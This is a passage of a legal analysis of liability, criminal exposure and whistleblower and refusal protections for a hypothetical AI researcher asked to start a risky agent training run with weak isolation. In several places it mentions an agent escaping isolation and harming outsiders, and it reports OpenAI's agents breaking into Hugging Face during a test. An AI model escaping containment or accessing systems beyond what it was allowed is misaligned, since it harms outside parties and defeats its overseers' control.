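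The right to indemnity also has practical limits. National Law Review's *California Court Decides Employer Had No Obligation To Pay Employee’s Attorney* points out that Section 2802 does not explicitly require the employer to provide a lawyer, so Lena might have to pay for her defense and claim the money back. Sarchet, Wiseman and Ostrem's *California Appellate Court Rejects Automatic Attorneys' Fees to an Employee* notes that the statute covers legal fees when a third party, such as a customer, sues over an employee's work. The court in that case refused to extend this coverage automatically to an employee who defeats a suit by her own employer, for instance over trade secrets. An employee sued by someone hurt in a dangerous run she started therefore has a firmer claim to legal fees than one whose employer sues her for revealing the run.

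Outside California, employees depend more on contracts and company bylaws. Delaware, where many large US companies incorporate, permits a company to indemnify an employee who acted in good faith. In a criminal case, she must also have had no reasonable cause to believe her conduct was unlawful. This test is stricter than California's because it takes into account what she should have realized.

Insurance may cover some of what remains. A company's general liability policy typically covers employees for work within the scope of their jobs, but excludes harm they expected or intended. Directors' and officers' insurance mainly protects senior executives and usually excludes bodily injury. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, so an AI company's general policy may not cover harm caused by a rogue model at all.

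California also forbids insurers from paying punitive damages, which courts add to punish a defendant. A jury can award them for despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. Lena's messages to her manager would help a claimant prove that her disregard was conscious.

### Crimes that require a guilty mind

An employer or insurer can pay an employee's damages but cannot serve the employee's prison sentence, so criminal law can deter people who would not be deterred by damages that someone else pays. It also requires more proof. Under the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1962), which many states have drawn on, a reckless person must knowingly run a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and the conduct must depart grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation.

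Lena is certainly conscious of the risk. Whether a 1% chance of serious harm is "substantial" depends on the harm, and a jury could well decide it is if people might die. The risk also looks hard to justify because a month's delay would have reduced it. A gross departure from normal behavior is the hardest element to prove. If rival laboratories run similar agents behind similar isolation, Lena's conduct may be normal for her industry, even if it is dangerous.

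Recklessness alone is rarely a crime. New York punishes people who recklessly create a substantial risk of serious injury, even when nobody gets hurt, but California has no general offense of this kind. If Lena starts the run in California and nothing goes wrong, she has probably not committed a crime.

If the hospital patient died, prosecutors could consider charging Lena with involuntary manslaughter, which carries up to four years in custody in California. The offence includes causing a death through a lawful but dangerous act done "without due caution and circumspection". That phrase means gross or reckless carelessness, well beyond what a civil claim requires. Prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Lena's conduct caused the death, even though the model chose its own route to the hospital. No court has yet decided whether a person in Lena's position is to blame for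 a model's choices.

Uthmeier faced a version of this problem in Florida when he opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 over ChatGPT's advice to a gunman who killed two people at Florida State University. He said his prosecutors had told him that "if it was a person on the other end of that screen", they would be charging that person with murder. Because ChatGPT is not a person, prosecutors would need a human or corporate defendant whose own conduct and state of mind fit the offense.

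Computer-misuse laws fit an escaped agent even less well. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization, and California's equivalent covers those who do it knowingly. Under the federal act, recklessness matters only when someone who has intentionally broken in then causes damage. Lena does not want the model to enter anybody's computer, and strongly suspecting that it might is probably not enough to meet either standard. But if she saw that the agent had entered an outside server and let it continue out of curiosity, a prosecutor could argue that she intended the access.

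The same gap applies to the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Unless someone at OpenAI wanted or knowingly permitted the intrusion, the staff who set up the test lacked the intent these offenses require. No charge, lawsuit or regulatory action against an individual employee over the break-in appears to be public. Hugging Face could in principle sue for negligence, though the rule about purely financial losses might limit its claim. The incident matters more for whoever runs the next test, because an engineer who reuses an isolation setup that has already failed cannot easily claim a break-in was unforeseeable.

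### Offenses aimed at managers

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors can convict an executive without proving that he knew about or intended the violation. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a drug company's president for shipping mislabeled and adulterated drugs, without proof that he knew about the shipments. In *United States v. Park* (1975), it upheld the conviction of the president of a national supermarket chain, who was fined $250 after inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse. Prosecutors had to show only that his position gave him the power to prevent or correct the violation and that he had not done so. An executive who was powerless to prevent or correct the violation has a defense.

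Both men had violated the federal food and drug act, which makes the violation itself a crime. SB 53 imposes civil fines, so prosecutors could not apply the doctrine to a breach of it. If a legislature made such a breach a crime, the most natural defendant would be whoever could have postponed the run, rather than Lena, who asked for a delay but could not order one.

California Penal Code section 387 comes closer to covering research at an AI company. It applies to companies and to managers who know of a "serious concealed danger" in a product or business practice. They have 15 days to report the danger to the state's workplace safety agency and warn affected employees in writing, but must do both immediately if someone faces an imminent risk of death or great bodily harm. A manager who knowingly stays silent can get up to three years in custody and a fine of up to $25,000.

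The definition of a manager includes people with management authority who are responsible for research or testing, which might cover Lena's manager but not Lena. Other conditions make prosecution unlikely. The danger must create a "substantial probability" of death or serious injury, and a 1% risk probably wouldn't meet that standard. The danger must also fall under one of several listed regulators, such as the Food and Drug Administration or the highway safety agency, none of which oversees AI training runs as such.

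The offense is still useful as a model because it punishes managers for staying silent, and prosecutors cannot use a manager's report against that manager except in a case about lying. This immunity resembles the reduced penalties for self-reporting that Arlen and Kraakman recommend for companies, and it gives managers less reason to avoid finding out about a problem. It would work better if it also covered researchers who write the first warning.

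### Fines in the AI statutes

AI-specific laws penalize companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, puts the maximum fine under SB 53 at $1 million per violation. A large developer can be fined for breaching its own safety framework, failing to report an incident or making prohibited statements. METR describes the fines in New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as similar. Both laws take effect in January 2027, although the Illinois framework and audit requirements do not apply until 2028.

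The EU can impose much larger fines. Under the AI Act, a provider of a general-purpose model can owe up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to METR, the EU's AI Office can enforce the provider's duties from August 2026. None of the four laws appears to set a penalty for an individual researcher who works on a non-compliant model.

These fines could still influence Lena's manager if they were large enough to change the company's plans. But a large developer under SB 53 has more than $500 million in revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of its revenue. Starting a training run a month earlier could easily be worth more than the fine.

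### Proposals to change the rules

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes holding developers strictly liable for harm from advanced AI, on the ground that building it is an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. He also wants courts to award punitive damages in smaller accidents that could have been far worse. A company cannot pay for a disaster that bankrupts it or destroys the courts, so these damages would make it pay for that risk in advance.

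Suppose a training run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $10 million. It also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $10 million accident that a court could handle. If the court would add $1 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the company would face an expected charge of $10 million for the disaster risk before it started the run. The $1 billion figure is right only if precautions reduce both risks in the same proportion. If a precaution prevents only small accidents, the company could avoid the charge without making a disaster less likely.

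Weil's proposal would also give Lena's manager a financial reason to grant the extra month. But the punitive award in the example is 100 times the actual harm, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. A judge would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen, and experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. A legislature could set the figures and require insurance, though insurers would face the same uncertainty when setting prices.

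Florida Attorney General Uthmeier has proposed criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). California came nearer to punishing individuals in 2024 with SB 1047, a predecessor of SB 53. Early versions required developers to certify their safety compliance under penalty of perjury. Critics warned that developers could go to prison for misjudging a model, while supporters answered that perjury requires a deliberate lie. Legislators removed the perjury provision before passing the bill, which the governor then vetoed.

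The best argument for prison is that rich executives can treat damages as a cost of business, especially when the company pays them. The argument is strongest for people who conceal dangerous test results or sign safety reports they know are false. A broad crime of reckless AI development would be riskier because, like other personal liability, it could drive away worried researchers, and executives could have junior staff sign the approvals. An offense limited to knowing deception would avoid most of these problems, but it would not stop a manager who openly acknowledges a danger and orders the run anyway.

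Some legislators want to reduce liability. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield AI developers from civil suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers make errors while using their products. Developers would have to publish technical documentation in return, and the shield would not cover recklessness. Supporters can argue that a doctor is better placed than a software company to catch a bad recommendation, and that companies disclose more when disclosure protects them from lawsuits. Critics can reply that publishing a model's weaknesses does not fix them, and that a company has less reason to fix them if it no longer pays for the harm they cause.

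The RISE Act would not affect a claim over Lena's run, since no professional was using the model when it escaped. A broader liability shield might. If it protected only the company, injured people would have a reason to sue the employees instead. In California, section 2802 would require the company to cover most of the employees' costs, but not those of an employee who had believed the work was illegal, so Lena could end up as the only employee still paying.

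## Laws that protect refusing to take part

A researcher who refuses to start a risky run avoids liability for what the model does next, but the company may dismiss her. Several laws limit when an employer can dismiss someone for refusing work. Most cover workers told to break the law or risk their own lives, and few would help a researcher whose task is lawful but might hurt other people.

### Refusing to break the law

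California's refusal clause, section 1102.5(c) of the Labor Code, lacks the "reasonable cause to believe" wording that protects employees who report suspected violations. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), the California Court of Appeal therefore held that an employee who refuses to take part in an activity must show that it would actually have broken the law.

Patrick Nejadian was a senior health official who had written Los Angeles County's manual on septic systems. After a wildfire destroyed a group of homes, his managers wanted to let the owners rebuild with their old systems. He refused to approve some of the plans because he thought they violated the plumbing code. A jury awarded him almost $300,000 for retaliation, but the appeals court reversed the verdict and entered judgment for the county.

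The court held that an employee must identify both the activity he refused and the specific law it would break. The judge then decides whether the activity would break that law, and the jury decides whether the employer punished him for refusing. Nejadian had mostly referred to "the Code" in general. The code allowed officials to make exceptions after a fire, and he had not shown that his managers' exceptions went too far. His lawyer argued that one approval breached the county's own rebuilding guidelines, but the court said the clause does not protect employees who refuse to breach guidelines.

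An employee who reports a suspected violation can be protected even if the belief is mistaken, as long as it is reasonable. Manuel Contreras complained that his employer, Green Thumb Produce, was violating California's Equal Pay Act by paying him less than his coworkers. The act covers pay gaps based on gender, race or ethnicity, and his had a different cause. He had read an official FAQ and spoken to a deputy labor commissioner, according to Plaintiff Magazine (2026). In December 2025, the Court of Appeal ruled that his mistake could still be reasonable and reversed a decision that had set aside his jury verdict of more than $182,000 (National Law Review). Manatt's *Reasonable—But Incorrect—Belief Can Support Whistleblower Claim in California* notes that the belief must concern a law that exists, though the employee may misread it. Contreras had a 10th-grade education, while Nejadian, who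 lost his case, had about twenty years of experience with the county when his dispute began.

An example with invented numbers shows what this difference could cost a researcher. Suppose Lena believes the run is illegal. She has a 60% chance of persuading a judge that it is, and a 70% chance of proving that the company dismissed her for refusing or reporting. Her chance of winning is 42% if she refuses, and 70% if she reports and her belief is clearly reasonable. If she has a 30% chance of being dismissed, would lose $2 million if dismissed, and would recover all of it if she won, refusing costs her $348,000 on average and reporting costs her $180,000.

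California's rules of proof otherwise favor the employee. The Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2024), uses a contributing-factor test, so she only has to show that her refusal contributed to her dismissal. The employer can still win by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

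A dismissal is often easier to connect to a refusal than to a report, since the employer may openly give the refusal as the reason. In *Nosal-Tabor v. Sharp Chula Vista Medical Center* (California Court of Appeal, 2015), a hospital said it had dismissed a nurse for "her refusal to perform her lawful job duties as directed", so the dispute was about whether the duties were lawful. She had refused to perform nurse-led cardiac stress tests because, she said, the hospital lacked the written procedures that state rules required. The court let her case continue. Unlike Nejadian, she could point to detailed regulations that supported her.

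Lena could report the suspected violation and refuse to start the run in the same email. If she were wrong about the law, she would have a retaliation claim over the report but not over the refusal. The company would then try to prove that it would have dismissed her for the refusal alone.

*Nejadian* also suggests that section 1102.5(c) does not protect an employee who refuses to break an ordinary company policy. It may protect one who refuses to breach a large developer's published safety framework, because that breach also violates SB 53. No court appears to have ruled on such a refusal, and the wording of the framework could defeat the claim. If a company promises strong isolation "where appropriate", Lena would have to show that it was appropriate here, much as Nejadian had to show that the fire exceptions did not apply.

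### Dismissals that violate public policy

An employee dismissed in California can also bring a public-policy claim. Gordon Tameny alleged that the oil company Atlantic Richfield dismissed him after 15 years for refusing to join an illegal scheme to fix gasoline prices. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield Co.* (1980), the Supreme Court of California allowed him to sue in tort, which covers civil wrongs other than broken contracts. An employee who wins a tort claim can receive damages for distress and punitive damages as well as lost pay. The court relied on a 1959 case about an employee who had refused to lie to a legislative committee.

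Both men had refused to commit a crime. *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co* (1998) concerned an aircraft-parts inspector who said his employer dismissed him for complaining that it was shipping defective parts. The Supreme Court of California ruled 5–2 in his favor, according to FindLaw's *Employment Law Group Update*, and held that safety regulations can express public policy when they are "tethered to" statutes. Green had complained rather than refused, and his claim depended on the regulations as well as the danger. Very few comparable regulations cover AI training.

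### The physician who would not continue

The decided case most like Lena's comes from New Jersey. Grace Pierce directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho Pharmaceutical. In 1975, she was the only medical doctor on a team developing loperamide, a liquid treatment for diarrhea in infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, whose safety was in dispute. The team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and a version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. But after an apparent directive from the marketing division, everyone except Pierce decided to go ahead with the original formula.

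Pierce told her supervisor that continuing would violate her understanding of the Hippocratic oath. He took her off the project and asked her to choose another. She felt that the company was demoting her, and she resigned. For its ruling, the court assumed that she had lost her job solely because of the dispute.

In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the Supreme Court of New Jersey created a right to sue for employees dismissed for refusing an act that would violate "a clear mandate of public policy", but decided that Pierce's case did not qualify. That policy can come from legislation, regulations, court decisions and, in some cases, a professional code of ethics, but not from an employee's personal morals. The court predicted "chaos" if a single doctor could decide by conscience whether a research project should continue.

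Two features of Pierce's case weakened it. She argued that saccharin was controversial but did not claim it was harmful, and her lawyer did not plan to offer expert evidence on its safety. Ortho also could not test the drug on people without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so the court concluded that she could not have harmed anyone by continuing her work. The court said the case would have been "far different" if the FDA had refused approval and Ortho had insisted on human tests anyway.

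The court accepted that professionals have a special duty to follow their codes of ethics, which may oblige them to refuse an employer's orders. But it found the Hippocratic oath's promise to "never do harm to anyone" too general to forbid this research. It also said that a code serving only the profession's interests would usually not be enough to protect a refusal. Justice Pashman dissented and would have given Pierce a trial. He pointed to more specific rules on medical experiments, including the Declaration of Helsinki and the Nuremberg Code, but the majority replied that Pierce had not relied on them.

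Other cases the court discussed show how much a specific law matters. An X-ray technician who refused to perform catheterizations could sue because it would have been illegal for her to perform them. A Colorado nurse who refused to cut her staff's overtime could not sue, even though she thought the cut would endanger patients, because the licensing statute she cited contained only general principles.

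Lena has a better argument about danger than Pierce did. No regulator has to approve her run, and the public could be at risk as soon as it starts. But her professional code is weaker, because AI researchers do not need a license and the instruction to "avoid harm" in the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, is about as general as the oath. Her company might also argue that she and her manager only disagree about a technical question, which is roughly how the court saw the dispute at Ortho.

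New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act of 1986 protects an employee who objects to or refuses to take part in something she reasonably believes is illegal or incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy on health, safety or the environment. She remains protected even if she is reasonably mistaken about the law, whereas in California she can lose protection for such a mistake.

The employee must still connect her objection to a legal or professional standard. According to O'Brien, Flynn and Janko, a judge must find a "substantial nexus" between the employer's conduct and a law, professional code or public policy before a jury can decide the claim. In *Hitesman v. Bridgeway* (2014), a nurse who had raised concerns about care at a nursing facility relied partly on the American Nurses Association's code of ethics. This argument failed because the code applied to him and not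 to the facility, according to Mondaq's *New Jersey Supreme Court Upholds Appellate Division's Decision To Toss Whistleblower Suit*. The facility's internal handbook did not help him either. A claim based on a code of ethics for AI researchers could fail for the same reason if the code did not also bind their employers.

The act protected Myron Mehlman, a toxicologist whom Mobil dismissed after he objected to the level of benzene in gasoline sold by Mobil's Japanese subsidiary. In 1998, the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld a verdict in his favor. The court said the act protects employees who object to conduct they reasonably believe is unlawful or "indisputably dangerous" to the public. Benzene is a well-established carcinogen, but experts could reasonably disagree about whether Lena's run is dangerous at all.

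### Dangers at work

US workplace-safety law gives employees a limited right to refuse work that could kill or seriously injure them. Under a federal regulation, 29 CFR 1977.12, the employee must act in good faith and have no reasonable alternative. A reasonable person in the same position would have to conclude that there is a real danger of death or serious injury and too little time to fix it through the usual enforcement channels. Where possible, the employee must also have asked the employer to correct the problem first.

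In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld this regulation. Two maintenance workers at an Ohio factory had refused to work on a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor, less than two weeks after a colleague had fallen through it and died. Whirlpool sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and put written reprimands in their files. The court noted that the regulation forbids employers from punishing workers for refusing a task but does not require employers to pay workers who refuse.

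This rule would not help Lena, because the people at risk from her run are hospital patients and other outsiders. It might help a colleague in a company biology lab whose manager tells her to handle a dangerous pathogen without protective equipment. California's version, section 6311 of the Labor Code, has a similar limit. According to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), it protects an employee who refuses work that violates safety laws, but only if the violation would create a real and apparent hazard to her or her coworkers.

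British law is broader. Section 100 of the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes it automatically unfair to dismiss an employee for taking appropriate steps to protect herself "or other persons" from a danger she reasonably believes is serious and imminent. *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999) involved a chef who refused to cook chicken he thought was unfit to eat. An appeal tribunal held that "other persons" includes members of the public.

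A researcher in London could therefore try to argue that starting a run would put the public in danger, without having to show that it was illegal. She would still have to persuade a tribunal that she reasonably believed the danger was serious and imminent. A 1% risk might be serious if many people could die, but imminence is harder to establish when the harm depends on what a model does over several days. The tribunal would also consider whether refusing was an appropriate step, given what she knew and what other help was available.

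### Refusing together

The National Labor Relations Act may protect employees who refuse as a group. It gives most private-sector workers, with or without a union, the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection". In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), seven workers walked out of a machine shop on a bitterly cold day because its furnace had broken down, and the company dismissed them for leaving without permission. The US Supreme Court ruled that the dismissals were unlawful and that it did not matter whether the decision to walk out was reasonable. Unlike Nejadian, workers protected by this act therefore do not have to prove that they were right.

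The purpose of the action matters more. The seven workers wanted a warmer workshop, which is plainly a working condition, while Lena and her colleagues want to protect the public. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, decided in *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004) that nursing-home staff had no protection when they called a state hotline about excessive heat, because their concern was for the residents rather than their own working conditions. Lena's team would have a better argument if they also objected to something that affected them as employees, such as their personal liability for an accident or punishment for writing down safety concerns.

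The act also excludes supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgment to hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, and courts have excluded managers who set company policy. A company could therefore dismiss a senior researcher who led a refusal but have to keep the junior colleagues who followed her. This is a serious weakness if senior researchers are the hardest to replace.

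Even a group with a suitable purpose may lose protection if its members refuse only one task. Labor lawyers call it a partial strike when employees stay at work and collect their pay but choose which orders to obey. In 1946, a federal appeals court found that the retailer Montgomery Ward could dismiss workers who stayed on the job but refused to process orders from a plant that was on strike. The reasoning is that employees may withhold their labor but may not work on terms they alone set.

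The conditional pledge described earlier, in which nine of twelve researchers agree to refuse a run, could fall into this category. To reduce the legal risk, the nine could stop all their work instead of only the run, though they would lose their pay. The company could not dismiss employees for striking over pay or conditions, but it could hire permanent replacements for them. Qualified replacements may be hard to find quickly, which might protect the researchers better than the act does.

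### A right to refuse research on grounds of conscience

Congress has already given some researchers a right to refuse lawful work. In 1974, it added research to the Church Amendments, conscience protections that originally covered abortion and sterilization. Under 42 U.S.C. § 300a-7(d), nobody may be required to assist in a health service program or research activity funded through the federal health department if doing so would violate their "religious beliefs or moral convictions". Another provision forbids recipients of the department's biomedical or behavioral research funding to discriminate against doctors and other health workers who refuse such research. It also protects those who take part in lawful research that their employer dislikes.

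The Church Amendments protect employees who refuse, on religious or moral grounds, to assist in research funded by the Department of Health and Human Services. An employee does not have to show that the research is illegal or dangerous. An AI researcher might qualify if she worked on a biology project funded by the National Institutes of Health, which is part of the department, but a privately funded training run is not covered. Even a researcher who qualifies might be unable to sue. In *Cenzon-DeCarlo v. Mount Sinai Hospital* (2010), a federal appeals court held that a nurse who said her hospital had forced her to assist in an abortion could not sue under the amendments. Enforcement is largely up to the department, which can investigate an institution it funds and threaten that funding.

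Legislators could extend a similar right to AI companies, but Lena's objection does not fit it well. A doctor who refuses to perform abortions usually objects to the procedure itself and can tell an employer so in advance. Lena is willing to train AI agents and would start this run after stronger isolation and a month of tests. Her objection is a judgment about risk, which her employer can dispute more easily than a moral conviction. A clause covering such judgments would let employees reopen technical decisions one run at a time, which is what worried the *Pierce* court.

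The right to refuse could also interfere with safety work. Companies test whether models can help with biological weapons by trying to get dangerous answers out of them, and some employees may sincerely object to doing that. Others could claim a moral objection to avoid a tedious assignment, and an employer has no good way to tell the difference.

A narrower law could reduce these drawbacks. It could require employees to give notice where possible and let the company deny an accommodation if reassigning the work would cause substantial hardship. Federal law on religious accommodation already has a similar exception. But this exception would give the least protection to the employees who are hardest to replace, whose refusals are most likely to stop a run. If the company can easily reassign the work, the law protects the employee's conscience but does little for the public.

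### The rules applied to Lena's run

The table shows how each rule would apply to three versions of the run. Lena works in California unless the table lists another place.

| Rule | Lawful but dangerous | Unlawful, such as hacking another firm | Against company policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5(c) | No protection | Protected if a judge agrees it would break the law | Not protected, unless breaching the policy also breaks a law such as SB 53 |
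| California public-policy claim | Unlikely to succeed | Strong if the law protects the public | Weak unless a statute or regulation supports the policy |
| New Jersey's 1986 act | Possible if a clear public policy covers the danger | Protected even if she is reasonably mistaken | Weak unless the policy reflects a legal or professional standard that binds the company |
| US workplace-danger rule | Only if workers face death or serious injury | Same | Same |
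| UK section 100 | Possible if she reasonably sees a serious and imminent danger | Same | Same |
| Joint refusal under federal labor law | Doubtful if the aim is only public safety or the group refuses only this task | Same | Same |
| Federal conscience clause | Only for research funded through the health department | Same | Same |

California could help employees who misread the law by adding the words "reasonably believes" to section 1102.5(c), as New Jersey did in its statute. This change would not protect Lena, because she thinks the run is legal. She would need a right to refuse based on danger to the public, closer to the British rule. Neither SB 53 nor the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act contains such a right.

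## General whistleblower laws an AI employee can use today

Lena has little legal protection if she refuses to start the run, but several general laws could protect her if she reports it. Each law covers only a protected disclosure, which is a report that meets the statute's conditions on what it says, who receives it and what the employee believes. These conditions vary so much that an email protected by one law may not be covered by another.

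### California's law on reporting violations

*CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (California Legislature, 2024) is the first law most AI researchers in California would turn to. Subdivision (b) protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. It covers reports to a government agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not to a journalist. It applies even when reporting problems is part of her job, as it is for many safety staff. It also protects her if her company punishes her because it wrongly suspects that she made a report, or because it expects her to make one.

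Lena's manager already knows how weak the isolation is, but that would not defeat her claim. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), a bartender complained to a nightclub owner about unpaid wages, and the owner fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. The Supreme Court of California held that telling an employer about a violation it already knows about still counts as a disclosure.

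A year earlier, the same court had made retaliation easier to prove. Wallen Lawson sold paint for PPG in Lowe's stores. He said his supervisor ordered him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong color, so that Lowe's would have to discount it and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson made two anonymous complaints to the company's ethics hotline and told the supervisor he would not take part. PPG stopped the practice but left the supervisor in charge of him, and later fired Lawson, saying he had missed his performance goals. A federal judge rejected his claim because he could not show that that reason was a pretext.

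Justice Kruger (2022), in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.*, held for a unanimous court that the judge should have used the contributing-factor test. Under that test, an employee whose report contributed to her dismissal can win even if the employer also had legitimate reasons, unless the employer proves that it would have dismissed her anyway. If Lena is dismissed after reporting a violation and missing two deadlines, she can win without proving that the deadlines played no part in the decision.

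The employer's defense can still leave her with nothing. In *Lampkin v. County of Los Angeles*, an employee proved every element of retaliation, but the jury awarded him no damages because it accepted that the county would have made the same decision anyway. An appeals court then reversed the trial judge's award of $450,000 in legal fees and costs, according to the law firm Proskauer. Employers can also win before trial, as Pfizer did in a federal case involving an analyst who had reported suspected illegal activity and whom the company had dismissed for poor performance (National Law Review's *California Federal Court Grants Employer Summary Judgment Despite Protected Whistleblowing* (2026)).

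The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023) created a presumption of retaliation when an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of protected activity. The presumption is in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which covers reports under section 1102.5 by referring to the chapter that contains it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497 (Smallwood-Cuevas)* (2023) explains that the employee no longer has to begin by proving a link between her report and her dismissal. But once the employer gives evidence of a legitimate reason, she must show that this reason is false. In the committee's example, an employer could still fire a worker caught stealing the day after making a complaint.

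Business groups objected that courts already consider timing and that three months can be too long to suggest a connection. Lena's first stock vests in about 90 days, and she would lose it if she were fired before then. If she reported a violation now, the presumption would apply for almost all of that time.

An employee can complain to the state's Labor Commissioner or sue for damages. The commissioner dismissed just over 90% of retaliation claims, which state senator Smallwood-Cuevas, who wrote the bill, blamed largely on the old burden of proof. An employee who wins may also receive a penalty of up to $10,000 from the employer, and the court can award legal fees. The penalty is far smaller than the $2 million Lena stands to lose in the earlier example, so the damages matter much more. California also lets her ask a judge for a temporary order restoring her job while the case continues,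 which could matter more than money to someone whose visa depends on the job.

Section 1102.5 does not protect employees who do not themselves believe that their information shows a violation, as Manatt notes in its account of the *Contreras* case. Lena thinks the run is dangerous but lawful, so she has no claim under the section unless she comes to believe that it involves a violation. She might change her mind if she compared the run with the company's published safety framework, which SB 53 requires a large developer to follow. She might also find that the company tells customers it monitors its agents' reasoning, although this run largely prevents such monitoring. That could violate laws against deceptive advertising.

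### Reporting to protect investors

Federal securities law gives employees another way to connect a danger to a legal violation. Whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg write in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of publicly traded companies with AI products. Congress passed the act in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

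Section 806 covers companies that have registered securities with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or must file regular reports with it, along with any subsidiaries included in their accounts. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are all listed, so a researcher at Google DeepMind, an Alphabet subsidiary, qualifies. OpenAI and Anthropic were apparently still private in early October 2026. If either sold shares to the public, its employees would gain protection when the registration took effect. Draft paperwork for a sale generally isn't enough.

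Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of a private company that works for a listed company. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the US Supreme Court extended section 806 to the staff of private firms that managed mutual funds. An employee of a private AI developer that supplies Microsoft could try the same argument. But the funds in that case had no employees of their own, and several lower courts have refused to extend section 806 to every supplier's internal disputes.

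The employee must reasonably believe that she is reporting mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or a violation of a federal law against defrauding shareholders. She can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the power to investigate. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), two auditors lost their case because they took their concerns to a Seattle newspaper.

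If the company retaliates, the employee has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days of her complaint, she can take the case to a federal court. The remedies are reinstatement, back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. Even if she signed an arbitration agreement, the employer cannot force the claim into private arbitration, though it often can with a claim under California law.

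Section 806 also uses the contributing-factor test, and in *Murray v. UBS* (2024) the Supreme Court held that the employee need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate. By contrast, Kruger's opinion requires proof of retaliatory intent under the California statute. An employee of a listed company can bring claims under both laws over one dismissal, as Wendy Cunning did against a biotech company in *Cunning v. Skye Bioscience, Inc.*, a Ninth Circuit case.

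The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects reports to fewer recipients but offers larger remedies. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), a real-estate executive reported suspected securities violations to senior managers, who then fired him. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him, because he had not gone to the SEC. An employee who has reported to the SEC can sue directly in federal court, usually within six years of the retaliation, and can recover twice her lost pay. The act's ban on retaliation applies to any employer, so it can protect someone at a private company who tells the SEC about fraud in a sale of shares.

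The order in which she acts therefore matters. Suppose Lena's company is private. She tells her manager on Friday that the company is misleading investors, he fires her on Monday, and she writes to the SEC on Tuesday. Dodd-Frank does not protect her because she reported to the SEC after she was fired. Sarbanes-Oxley does not either, unless she can use the argument about suppliers. She would have to rely on section 1102.5, which covers her internal report because misleading investors is illegal. If she had written to the SEC on Thursday, before telling her manager, she could also have had a Dodd-Frank claim, though she would still have to show that the company fired her because of that report.

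Under Dodd-Frank, the SEC also pays awards for original information that leads to more than $1 million in sanctions. It encourages employees to report internally first by treating their information as having arrived on the date of the internal report if they contact the SEC within 120 days. This rule preserves their priority for an award but does not protect their jobs during those 120 days, so employees who report internally first take a risk that those who go straight to the SEC avoid.

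### Turning a danger into a misstatement

To turn a safety concern about the run into a securities complaint, Lena would have to identify something the company told investors and explain why the run makes it false or misleading.

Suppose a document for investors states that the company tests its isolation systems before every long agent run. Lena could write that, despite this statement, the company plans to start a long run on Monday without those tests, using a setup that has already failed. Her safety complaint contained the same facts, but this message describes a possible fraud. The false statement does not have to appear in a formal filing, and a private company can commit securities fraud when it sells shares to a venture fund.

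A company's silence toward investors is usually lawful. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under the main antifraud rule over a pure omission, as opposed to a half-truth. If the company has told investors nothing about isolation, Lena may have no statement to correct. She has a better argument if the company has warned investors that an agent "could" escape when one already has. In a 2021 case against Alphabet, a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue over risk warnings that the company had left unchanged after discovering a security flaw in Google+.

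The statement must also be material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For uncertain events, courts weigh the probability against the size of the effect. Suppose the run has a 1% chance of causing an accident that would wipe $200 billion off an $800 billion company. The expected loss is $2 billion, or 0.25% of the company's value, and a court could reasonably disagree with Lena that this is material. At a 10% chance, it would be $20 billion, or 2.5%, and her case would be much stronger. Past failures are easier to use than predictions because nobody has to estimate their probability.

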